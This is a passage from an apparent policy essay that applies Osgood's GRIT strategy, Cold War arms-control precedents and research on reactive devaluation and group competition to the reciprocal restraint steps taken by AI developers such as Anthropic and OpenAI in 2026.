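Reciprocated steps don't necessarily build trust either. Suppose A initially thinks its rival is 40% likely to be sincere. If half of all opportunists exploit the first step, a rival that reciprocates is 57% likely to be sincere. If half of the remaining opportunists exploit the second, reciprocating again raises the figure to 73%, above the two-thirds threshold. But if every opportunist waits until the last step to exploit A, A's estimate stays at 40% until then. Patell and Guest expect an aggressive state to wait in this way.

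### GRIT in the laboratory

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick's *Inducing Trust* (1968) reports an early test of Osgood's proposal. Players in an extended prisoner's dilemma chose how many of their missiles to convert into factories. Both did well if both converted, but a player who kept missiles could take advantage of one who didn't.

Some subjects played each other, while others unknowingly played a program. The program either matched the subject's last move or went slightly further towards disarmament than the subject had. In some conditions, players could also reveal their intended moves beforehand.

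Both programs drew more cooperation than real pairs achieved. The more generous one did best when it announced its moves honestly, but it had little advantage over simple matching. Pilisuk later proposed GRIT as an alternative to escalation in Ukraine, according to the Basel Peace Office.

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed the wider evidence on GRIT in a 1978 article for *Psychological Bulletin*. He divided it into ten points and found that experiments generally supported them. But most of those experiments tested a single element, such as whether people trust a partner who keeps small promises, and many of the researchers had not set out to test GRIT. Support for each element doesn't prove that the whole procedure works, particularly between governments or companies.

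The ability to retaliate is one of the better-supported elements of this approach. In an experiment published in 1967, Morton Deutsch and colleagues had an accomplice follow one of several strategies. When the accomplice responded to attacks with kindness, many subjects took advantage, especially if the rewards encouraged competition. The accomplice did better by rewarding cooperation and defending himself without punishing the subject. A developer that promised to hold back no matter what its rivals did would be following the kind strategy.

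Moving first particularly worries developers, because a rival can see what they have given up before responding. Another experiment recreated this situation by varying the order of play in a prisoner's dilemma. Some subjects chose after the simulated player, so they could exploit its cooperation without risk.

In the control condition, subjects who chose second cooperated less than the others. GRIT produced more cooperation than the control condition in every order of play, starting in the second of three blocks of rounds. The difference lasted through the third block, even though the simulated player had stopped retaliating by then. This is encouraging, but the subjects had little to gain by cheating at the end, while a developer might gain an entire market.

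GRIT and tit-for-tat differ most when both sides are already racing, because two developers that each copy the other's last move will race forever. To end the race, one of them has to hold back even though the other's recent behaviour gives it no reason to. In the assurance game, that developer loses 2 before its rival responds and then gains 2 in every later round, so it recovers the loss after one round of mutual restraint. If the rival never responds, the developer has lost 2 and gained nothing, or lost only 0.2 if it took a step one tenth the size.

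In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (1978), Lindskold and Michael Collins found that GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat from both groups and individuals. This may be partly because GRIT includes announcements and plain tit-for-tat doesn't. Pilisuk and Skolnick found a much smaller difference between generosity and matching, which also suggests that announcements matter. If they do, a developer should put as much effort into explaining its steps as into making them generous.

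In all these experiments, the researchers programmed the partner that used GRIT, so its offers were genuine and it never abandoned the strategy. The subjects could also see its moves. The results therefore show that GRIT can lead ordinary people to cooperate, but not that it would protect a developer from a patient, opportunistic rival that could cheat in secret.

### Kennedy's initiatives in 1963

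In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. He also said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later treated what followed as a real-world test of ideas like Osgood's, and called it "the Kennedy experiment".

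| When in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 June | Kennedy announces the halt to atmospheric tests |
| Mid-June | Soviet newspapers print his speech; the Soviet Union stops opposing United Nations observers in Yemen; the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announces an end to the production of strategic bombers |
| June | The United States stops opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the United Nations |
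| 20 June | The two countries sign an agreement on a hotline |
| 5 August | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| October | Kennedy approves grain sales to the Soviet Union; both countries support a United Nations resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit |

The sequence fits several of Osgood's rules. Kennedy announced his step publicly, without waiting for a concession. The steps covered different subjects, and each government could choose a reply that suited it. The United States also kept its nuclear arsenal, so it could have resumed testing if the Soviet Union had.

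Each country could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away, so the most important promise, not to conduct them, was easy to check. The end of bomber production was harder to confirm. Khrushchev may also have given up very little by it, because missiles were replacing bombers. Kennedy's sacrifice was modest too, since the United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests the year before.

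The exchange continued after Kennedy's death in November. The Arms Control Association's *JFK's American University Speech Echoes Through Time* credits the speech with leading to reciprocal troop reductions in Europe and pledges by Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States to produce less fissile material. It also links the speech to the later negotiations that produced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

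It's hard to say how much of this Kennedy's initiative caused. The Cuban crisis had frightened both governments. The Soviet Union was falling out with China, which gave it a reason to improve relations with the West, and a poor harvest meant it needed grain. Negotiators had already been working on a test ban for years.

Khrushchev had also agreed to high-level talks on a test ban before he heard the speech. According to the Office of the Historian's *328. Editorial Note*, Kennedy used the speech to announce that the talks would soon begin in Moscow. The speech therefore can't have caused that agreement, although it may have helped the talks succeed.

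The results were also more limited than the list of agreements implies. The treaty allowed underground tests, and both countries continued them. The Soviet Union built far more long-range missiles later in the 1960s. Etzioni thought the American government slowed down in the autumn of 1963 partly because the early steps had worked too well. Public hopes had risen quickly, West Germany was objecting, and an election year was coming. Osgood's plan calls for larger steps after each success, but a leader may find it harder to win support at home for those.

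### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The United States took a much bolder step on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that it would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take strategic bombers off alert.

*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) describes these measures as "unilateral-reciprocal". The United States would act on its own while challenging the Soviet Union to do something comparable. According to Koch, only two proposals required Soviet participation, one for talks and one for the formal agreement that became the START II treaty. The United States told the Soviet leadership and close allies only hours before announcing the measures, so they had no time to bargain over the details.

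The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied on 5 October. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of tactical missiles, and to take tactical weapons off surface ships. He also took bombers off alert and announced a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Bush added further cuts on 28 January 1992, and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, followed with his own the next day. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. According to Koch, the United States has never made another nuclear reduction as large in so short a time.

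Bush followed Osgood's advice to act first and let the other side choose how to respond, but he began with a large step. He could take that risk because the United States still had thousands of strategic warheads and could largely do without the weapons it was giving up, even if Gorbachev did nothing.

It isn't clear who made the first move. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Bush may have been responding late to an invitation his government had once ignored. A developer whose step gets no reply may likewise get one later, though few companies could wait several years.

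Neither side gained the right to inspect the weapons the other had promised to destroy. The United States could see some changes, such as bombers leaving alert, but it couldn't count warheads inside Russian storage sites. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, said that Russia had not fully kept its commitments. Russia answered that the initiatives were goodwill gestures that created no legal obligations. American estimates of Russia's remaining tactical arsenal have ranged from about 1,000 to 2,000 warheads.

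Other causes could explain much of the outcome. A failed coup in August 1991 had made both governments worry about who controlled Soviet weapons, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. Its eastern European allies had already left its military alliance, so short-range American weapons in Germany had lost most of their purpose. Both sides also wanted to save money. Each might have made large cuts even if the other had made none.

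Formal verification doesn't guarantee lasting cooperation either. Sokov and Potter warned in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (2018) that mutual accusations of noncompliance could destroy the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, even though it had included years of on-site inspections.

### The AI companies' steps of autumn 2026

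Amodei's September essay also set out a graduated plan. Anthropic would unilaterally let in embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would then coordinate, and governments would seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order. He didn't present the plan as GRIT, but comparing the companies' behaviour with Osgood's rules shows where it fell short.

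| Osgood's rule | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the step first | Yes for evaluators; the training delay first appeared in a prospectus | Yes for evaluators; its September pause followed an incident |
| Carry it out as announced | Gave METR access within five weeks; the delay was to last until at least January | Let in assessors on much narrower terms than it had promised |
| Let rivals see it | METR can publish its findings, but rivals can't see when training starts | Published its perplexity figures, but nobody outside can verify them |
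| Invite a response without demanding one | Encouraged others to follow, but asked governments to compel them | Asked other developers to agree on common standards |
| Keep the ability to retaliate | Kept its products and smaller-scale research | Kept its products and could resume training |
| Take a larger step if rivals respond | No clear example | No clear example |

The evaluator pledge came closest to Osgood's procedure, GRIT. Anthropic announced it without waiting for anyone, Altman promised to match it, and METR was soon working inside Anthropic. OpenAI's reply in November was much smaller than what Altman had promised. Under GRIT, a small reply is better than none, but the next offer should be modest too. Anthropic's November delay doesn't seem to have depended on OpenAI's reply.

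In October, Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay, so the delay it announced eight days after OpenAI published its perplexity figures on 22 November was not a response to them, though a reader could easily take it for one. OpenAI's pause in September followed its own security incident, so it was not a response to Anthropic either. Each developer may have encouraged the other, but neither has shown that it would have acted differently if the other had done nothing.

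OpenAI's disclosure invited reciprocation more clearly. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors and called them "a first step" towards a common measure. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI employee, thanked the company and said this was more than Anthropic had shared.

Other developers mainly replied with opinions. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers said a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief said developers' scores are not directly comparable. These objections are reasonable, but a developer that disliked perplexity could have published a measure it preferred, and that would still have counted as reciprocation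 under Osgood's rules.

Google gave the least sign of reciprocating. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, partly attributed its faster improvements and releases to progress in recursive self-improvement, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 凤凰网's *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026). That report appeared on 29 November, the day before Anthropic publicised its delay, so it isn't evidence of how Google would respond to the delay. But Google had already had more than two months to respond to Amodei's first essay.

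Anthropic started small in one respect. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop its successor, but Anthropic's own experimental wait is only 14 days. The shorter wait limits what Anthropic loses if no other developer follows, and leaves room for a larger step if others do.

But Anthropic hasn't said it would lengthen the wait if OpenAI or Google adopted one. The delay in training has a similar weakness. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that any extension would depend on Anthropic's own progress, so rivals have no incentive to respond.

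The steps also don't clearly form the rising sequence that Osgood described. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later said that this had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Tech Trenches contrasted those four months with the six-week delay announced in November, though the comparison is imperfect because the first delayed the release of a finished model and the second delayed the training of a new one.

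Holding back a release is easier for rivals to see. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. A competitor would know at once if Anthropic ended that pause, but not if it ended the training delay. Any internal use would still be hidden, as with OpenAI's shelved model.

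A sequence closer to Osgood's could use facts that evaluators can check. For example, Anthropic could ask METR to report whether Anthropic had kept to the 14-day wait after its next model. It could also announce that it would wait 28 days after the following model if another frontier developer chose a wait of any length and let an evaluator confirm it. If no developer accepted, Anthropic would have lost only the original 14 days.

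Lawyers might object to a public offer to slow down further if a competitor does the same, because it could look like an attempt to reduce competition. Alaga and Schuett advised developers not to encourage one another to pause. Asking Congress to set the waiting period avoids much of that risk, but it lets rivals put off slowing down until Congress acts. An offer to publish more, or to give evaluators more access, would probably be safer than an offer to delay products.

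Publishing capability figures would also be easier to repeat than delaying work. Osgood wanted the first side to persist for a while even if it got no reply, but companies that compete so closely can't keep delaying for long. Two unanswered six-week delays could use up a three-month lead, while a developer could publish a new capability figure every month without stopping work.

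## How groups in conflict read each other's concessions

People tend to rate an offer lower because an adversary made it, a tendency psychologists call reactive devaluation. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out real weaknesses in the measure, but they might have been more forgiving if a university had proposed it.

The calculations so far assume that a rival can judge how likely sincere developers and opportunists are to make a given concession. Executives don't have these probabilities. They have to interpret the concession, usually in a meeting, and it comes from a company they have been trying to beat for years.

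### The same offer from different sides

In an early experiment, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to drastically cut their nuclear weapons. The researchers varied only the plan's supposed author.

| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan favoured the United States or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
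| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Compared with the analysts, Reagan's name added 10 percentage points and Gorbachev's took away 36.

Some of this suspicion is reasonable. A pedestrian who can't assess an arms plan can still guess that Gorbachev wouldn't have proposed it unless it helped the Soviet Union. The mistake is to assume that anything good for one side must be bad for the other, when both might be safer with fewer missiles. Two sincere AI developers considering mutual restraint could make the same mistake.

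The results of a second study are harder to explain as sensible guesswork. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes a dispute at Stanford, where students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. The researchers asked students to compare two compromises. Stanford could sell some of the shares immediately, or promise to sell all of them if apartheid had not ended within two years.

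When neither plan seemed imminent, 69% of students thought the immediate sale was the bigger concession. The share rose to 85% among students who heard that Stanford was about to choose the two-year deadline, and fell to 40% among those who heard that it was about to choose the immediate sale. The students knew the terms of both plans, so they could learn little from the university's choice except which plan it found easier to accept. Likewise, if a developer delays a training run, its rivals may say it should have published its capability scores instead, and if it publishes the scores, they may say it should have delayed the run.

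*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) tested the effect on people living through a conflict. Israeli Jews read a real Israeli government peace plan and liked it less if they thought the Palestinians had written it. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

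People can also see rivals within their own country as adversaries. Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for Israelis and good for the Palestinians. An AI company's more competitive employees might react the same way to a concession by their own chief executive.

Maoz and colleagues also studied whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on who they think wrote it. AI companies' announcements can easily be interpreted in different ways, as with the smaller-scale research that Anthropic continued during its delay.

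### Costly signals persuade the people who least need persuading

Making a bigger sacrifice doesn't necessarily make a concession more convincing, because the receiver also has to believe that it was a sacrifice. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) used two survey experiments to study how members of the American public reacted to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to change their minds about Iran were those who needed the least reassurance, so signals that involved a sacrifice made Americans disagree more.

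The same thing could happen on a company's board. Suppose one director puts the chance that a rival is sincere at 60%, and another puts it at 40%. The rival announces a delay. The first director thinks a sincere company was three times as likely as an opportunist to do this, so her estimate rises to 82%. The second thinks any company would have done it, so his estimate stays at 40%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 42.

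Experience may not correct this. In a study of Israel's parliament by Yarhi-Milo and colleagues, the credibility members gave to costly signals varied with their general views on foreign policy, not with how much military or political experience they had.

A group is more likely to read a concession as a sign of good faith if it already partly trusts the side making it. The most suspicious executives at a rival developer may need a different kind of evidence, such as a report from an evaluator they helped choose.

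### Why groups are harder to reassure

Developers decide as groups, and groups tend to be more competitive than individuals. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons between the two in *Beyond the Group Mind*. In a typical experiment, either two people or two small groups played a prisoner's dilemma. The groups generally cooperated less.

The gap was larger when each group made a joint decision than when its members decided separately. It was also larger when the two sides' interests conflicted severely and when they could talk freely. Talking seems to help individuals trust each other more than it helps groups. The gap was smaller when the researchers had the opponent reciprocate than when they had it cooperate unconditionally. This fits the experiments on GRIT, in which people often took advantage of unconditional kindness.

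Psychologists have proposed several reasons for the difference:

- **Fear.** People expect groups to be hostile and untrustworthy, so they protect themselves.
- **Greed.** Members give each other support for taking a selfish option that each might be embarrassed to choose alone.
- **Anonymity.** The other side can't tell which member argued for cheating, so nobody has to take personal responsibility.
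- **Loyalty.** Members feel obliged to do the best they can for their own group.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, fear and greed both lead players to defect. Chester Insko, John Schopler and colleagues separated the two motives by adding a third option, withdrawing for a modest payoff whatever the other side did. A frightened player can withdraw and be safe, while a greedy one still has to defect. Groups both withdrew and defected more often than individuals, so fear explained only part of their behavior.

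Leaders may feel the most pressure to be loyal to their group. Pinter and colleagues (2007), in *Reduction of Interindividual–Intergroup Discontinuity*, found that leaders who were accountable to their group competed more than individuals did. The difference disappeared when leaders were both unaccountable and prone to guilt. This is awkward for AI companies, because accountability to shareholders or a board is usually considered a safeguard. Anthropic's stock-market listing may have made false statements riskier, but may also have made its executives less willing to make concessions.

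*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on reactive devaluation (discounting an offer because a rival made it) and two other biases. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether a leader decided or the members decided as equals. More diverse groups were just as biased and slightly more likely to disagree. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer added that groups seem to make worse decisions in some contexts. So a developer can't count on a rival's board to correct its chief executive's suspicions.

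A group can also be slow to change its mind. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues had individuals and groups judge how willing an adversary was to stand firm. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals did and revised them less after receiving new information. First impressions may therefore matter more to a group than any later signal, even a costly one.

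If groups judge good faith in the same way, a developer would have to send many more signals. Suppose a rival is 40% confident that the developer is sincere and needs to be 67% confident. If each concession is twice as likely to come from a sincere developer as from an opportunist, two independent concessions are enough. If a committee thinks each is only 1.4 times as likely to come from a sincere developer, it needs four. If the committee also starts at 30%, it needs five, and few developers could delay five training runs in a row.

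### Helping one's own side without harming the other

Competitive groups may contain very few people who want to hurt their rivals. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) devised a game to find out, which they described in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*. Two groups of three play, and each member decides what to do with some tokens. The payoffs from each token are:

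| What a member does with a token | Member gets | Each teammate gets | Each member of the other group gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts it in the pool that helps its own group | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Puts it in the pool that also harms the other group | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A member who gives up a token loses 1 and brings the group a total of 3. The two pools help the group equally, so the only reason to choose the harmful one is to leave the other group worse off. If all six members put a token in the harmless pool, each ends up with 3, whereas if they all choose the harmful one, each gains 3 and loses 3.

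Members gave almost exclusively to the harmless pool. When they could talk to their teammates beforehand, they gave more to their own group but did no more harm to the other. Halevy and colleagues compared this with an older game that has only the harmful pool. In that game, members could not help their teammates without hurting the other group, so an observer could easily mistake their loyalty for hatred.

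The race between AI developers is closer to the older game, because an engineer who improves a company's next model helps her colleagues and thereby hurts a competitor. Rivals that see everyone working as hard as they can may conclude that the company wants to crush them, when most of its staff just want it to succeed. Moving employees into safety and security, as Anthropic did, gives them another way to help the company. But the company still has to pay them, and it may not be able to if it falls far enough behind.

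Ori Weisel and Robert Böhm found some limits to this good news in *"Ingroup Love" and "Outgroup Hate" in Intergroup Conflict Between Natural Groups* (2015), which used similar games with football fans and supporters of political parties. People were generally reluctant to harm the other group, except when moral differences divided the groups. Greater enmity also made people less willing to help the other side, even when it did not make them more willing to harm it.

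Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, so some staff may see the rivalry in moral terms. Much of what developers need from each other is help, such as a warning about a failed safety test, which a company could withhold without feeling that it had attacked anyone.

### Overestimating the other side's hostility

Rivals can also misjudge what the other side thinks of them. In *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts* (2020), Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara reported seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 participants. In the political experiments, Democrats and Republicans guessed how much the other party would object to something their own party did. Lees and Cikara then compared the guesses with what members of the other party said.

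People consistently expected a more negative reaction than they would have received when the groups were competing, but not when they were cooperating. Those who guessed less accurately were also more likely to believe the other party was being deliberately obstructive. After learning how wrong they had been, participants became less likely to attribute bad motives to the other party, and those who had been most wrong changed the most.

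Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using a political or social division that mattered in each country. In *The General Fault in Our Fault Lines*, they reported that both the misjudgement and the benefit of correcting it broadly replicated.

It is less clear how long a correction lasts. The best evidence concerns a related misperception about political violence. *Correcting Inaccurate Metaperceptions Reduces Americans' Support for Partisan Violence* (Mernyk et al., 2022) found that Democrats and Republicans each greatly overestimated the other side's support for violence. Learning the real figures reduced people's own support for it, and the effect was still present about a month later. That is a good result for one short message, but a month is shorter than Anthropic's six-week delay, and a dispute between two companies would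 produce new grievances in the meantime.

A similar correction for AI developers could start with an anonymous survey. An independent organisation could ask employees at each company whether they would want their employer to hold back if its rivals did, then ask them to guess how the other companies' employees had answered. If OpenAI's staff guessed that 30% of Anthropic's staff had said yes and the real figure was 70%, publishing the result might help.

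Correcting people's fears about a rival works only if those fears are exaggerated, and the most important fear may be accurate. A rival's employees could overwhelmingly favour mutual restraint while its executives planned to race. A survey of attitudes also doesn't show whether anyone has started a training run. It could help sincere developers that underestimate each other's good faith, but it would reveal very little about an opportunist.

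Asking executives to imagine their rival's point of view is riskier than giving them figures. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tried this with members of the Chinese and American publics in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). Taking the other country's perspective changed people's policy preferences, often towards escalation. The same could happen between companies. An executive who imagines being Google, with the fastest releases and no promise to break, may conclude that Google will never stop.

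### Do these findings apply to AI companies?

None of these experiments involved AI companies, and most used students or members of the public who had little to lose. Experienced executives with large sums at stake and lawyers to advise them might judge a concession more carefully than a pedestrian would judge an arms plan.

Experience makes less difference than this objection assumes, at least in politics. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer combined 162 pairs of results from experiments that gave political elites and the public the same treatment. He concluded that political scientists had overstated how differently the two groups make decisions. James Druckman and colleagues (2023) also found that correcting American state legislators' misperceptions of the other party reduced their support for undemocratic practices. But politicians aren't technology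 executives either, so this evidence only shifts the burden of proof to those who raise the objection.

Some features of AI companies should make suspicion less of a problem. Staff move between them, so many people at one company have worked with people at another and know who is trustworthy. By contrast, most Americans who judged Gorbachev's supposed plan had never met a Soviet official. Companies also have time to study a rival's announcement and can buy access to its products.

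Realistic detail may weaken the effects too. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated several survey experiments with different amounts of background information. Calling a scenario hypothetical made no substantial difference, but adding detail weakened the treatments' effects. Executives know far more about each other than a survey can convey, so which company made an offer may matter less to them than Gorbachev's name did to the pedestrians.

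Other features of the AI industry could make developers more likely to misread each other's concessions. Former colleagues who now work for rivals sometimes hold grudges against each other. Competition lawyers discourage the private conversations that could clear up a misunderstanding. Lawyers and security staff are also responsible for finding what could go wrong with an offer, so a meeting about a rival's concession may include several of them and nobody responsible for identifying its benefits.

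Who attends that meeting can affect the outcome. Tyler Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), analysed 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the debate, even after the researchers allowed for the presidents' own leanings. The researchers couldn't assign advisers at random, so presidents may have brought in hawks when they already expected a fight. These discussions are still closer to those in a real boardroom than any of the laboratory games are.

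Leaders may also misread their own side. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer and colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public over twenty years. The elites consistently thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. If AI executives similarly overestimate how much their staff or investors would object to a concession, they may reject one that would have met little opposition.

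Reactive devaluation probably affects AI companies, because researchers have found it in such different settings, but nobody knows how strongly. It's also very hard to identify in a single case. Google DeepMind's objections to perplexity were technically sound, and only an experiment that credited the same measure to different companies could show whether OpenAI's name had made the objections harsher.

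### Making a concession easier to accept

**It helps to send a concession through a messenger the other side trusts.** In *The impact of third-party communications on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations*, Maoz found that Israelis judged a compromise more favourably when Israeli news presented it as an American appeal rather than a Palestinian one. In the nuclear experiment, replacing Gorbachev with unnamed analysts closed 36 points of the 46-point gap between him and Reagan.

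It is easier to keep a rival's name off a proposal than off a concession. A university or an evaluator could propose a common capability test, and Google might then consider it on its merits. But if Anthropic delays a model, everyone will know that Anthropic did it. A third party can still help by confirming the facts and explaining why they matter, provided the other company considers it neutral. METR is better placed to do this than an assessor that only one company has accepted, unless the other company distrusts METR's links to Anthropic's investors.

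The Stanford students valued a concession less once the university had settled on it. Ross suggested finding out beforehand what the other side wants, or letting it choose from several concessions. A developer could ask its rivals whether they would most value a monthly capability score, a fixed date for an evaluator's report, or confirmation that the developer had kept to a waiting period. A rival will find it harder to call a concession worthless if it asked for that concession.

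The developer should offer only things it can give away without serious loss, because an opportunist will ask for whatever is most commercially useful. If a rival asked for technical details that reveal how to train a better model, the developer would also learn something about that rival.

If rivals decide for themselves how much a concession hurt the developer that made it, the developer should give them specific figures. Amodei called the loss from Anthropic's delay substantial, which readers could interpret however they liked. The number of chips left idle, the number of engineers reassigned and the expected delay to the next release would have been harder to dismiss, especially if METR had checked them.

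The developer should also mention what it gains from a concession, such as Anthropic's extra time for security. A suspicious rival will find the benefit anyway, but it will have less to discover if the developer has already subtracted that benefit from what it says it is giving up.

**Offers should leave time for an answer.** In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that people instinctively retaliate and stand firm, but more often choose diplomacy when they think carefully. Their evidence includes an experiment that put people under time pressure and an analysis of what American foreign policy leaders wrote and said during the Cold War. OpenAI published its complaint about other laboratories' standards within hours of Anthropic's announcement. An offer that stays open for a month gives a rival's board time to get past its first reaction and the people there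 who favour restraint time to make their case.
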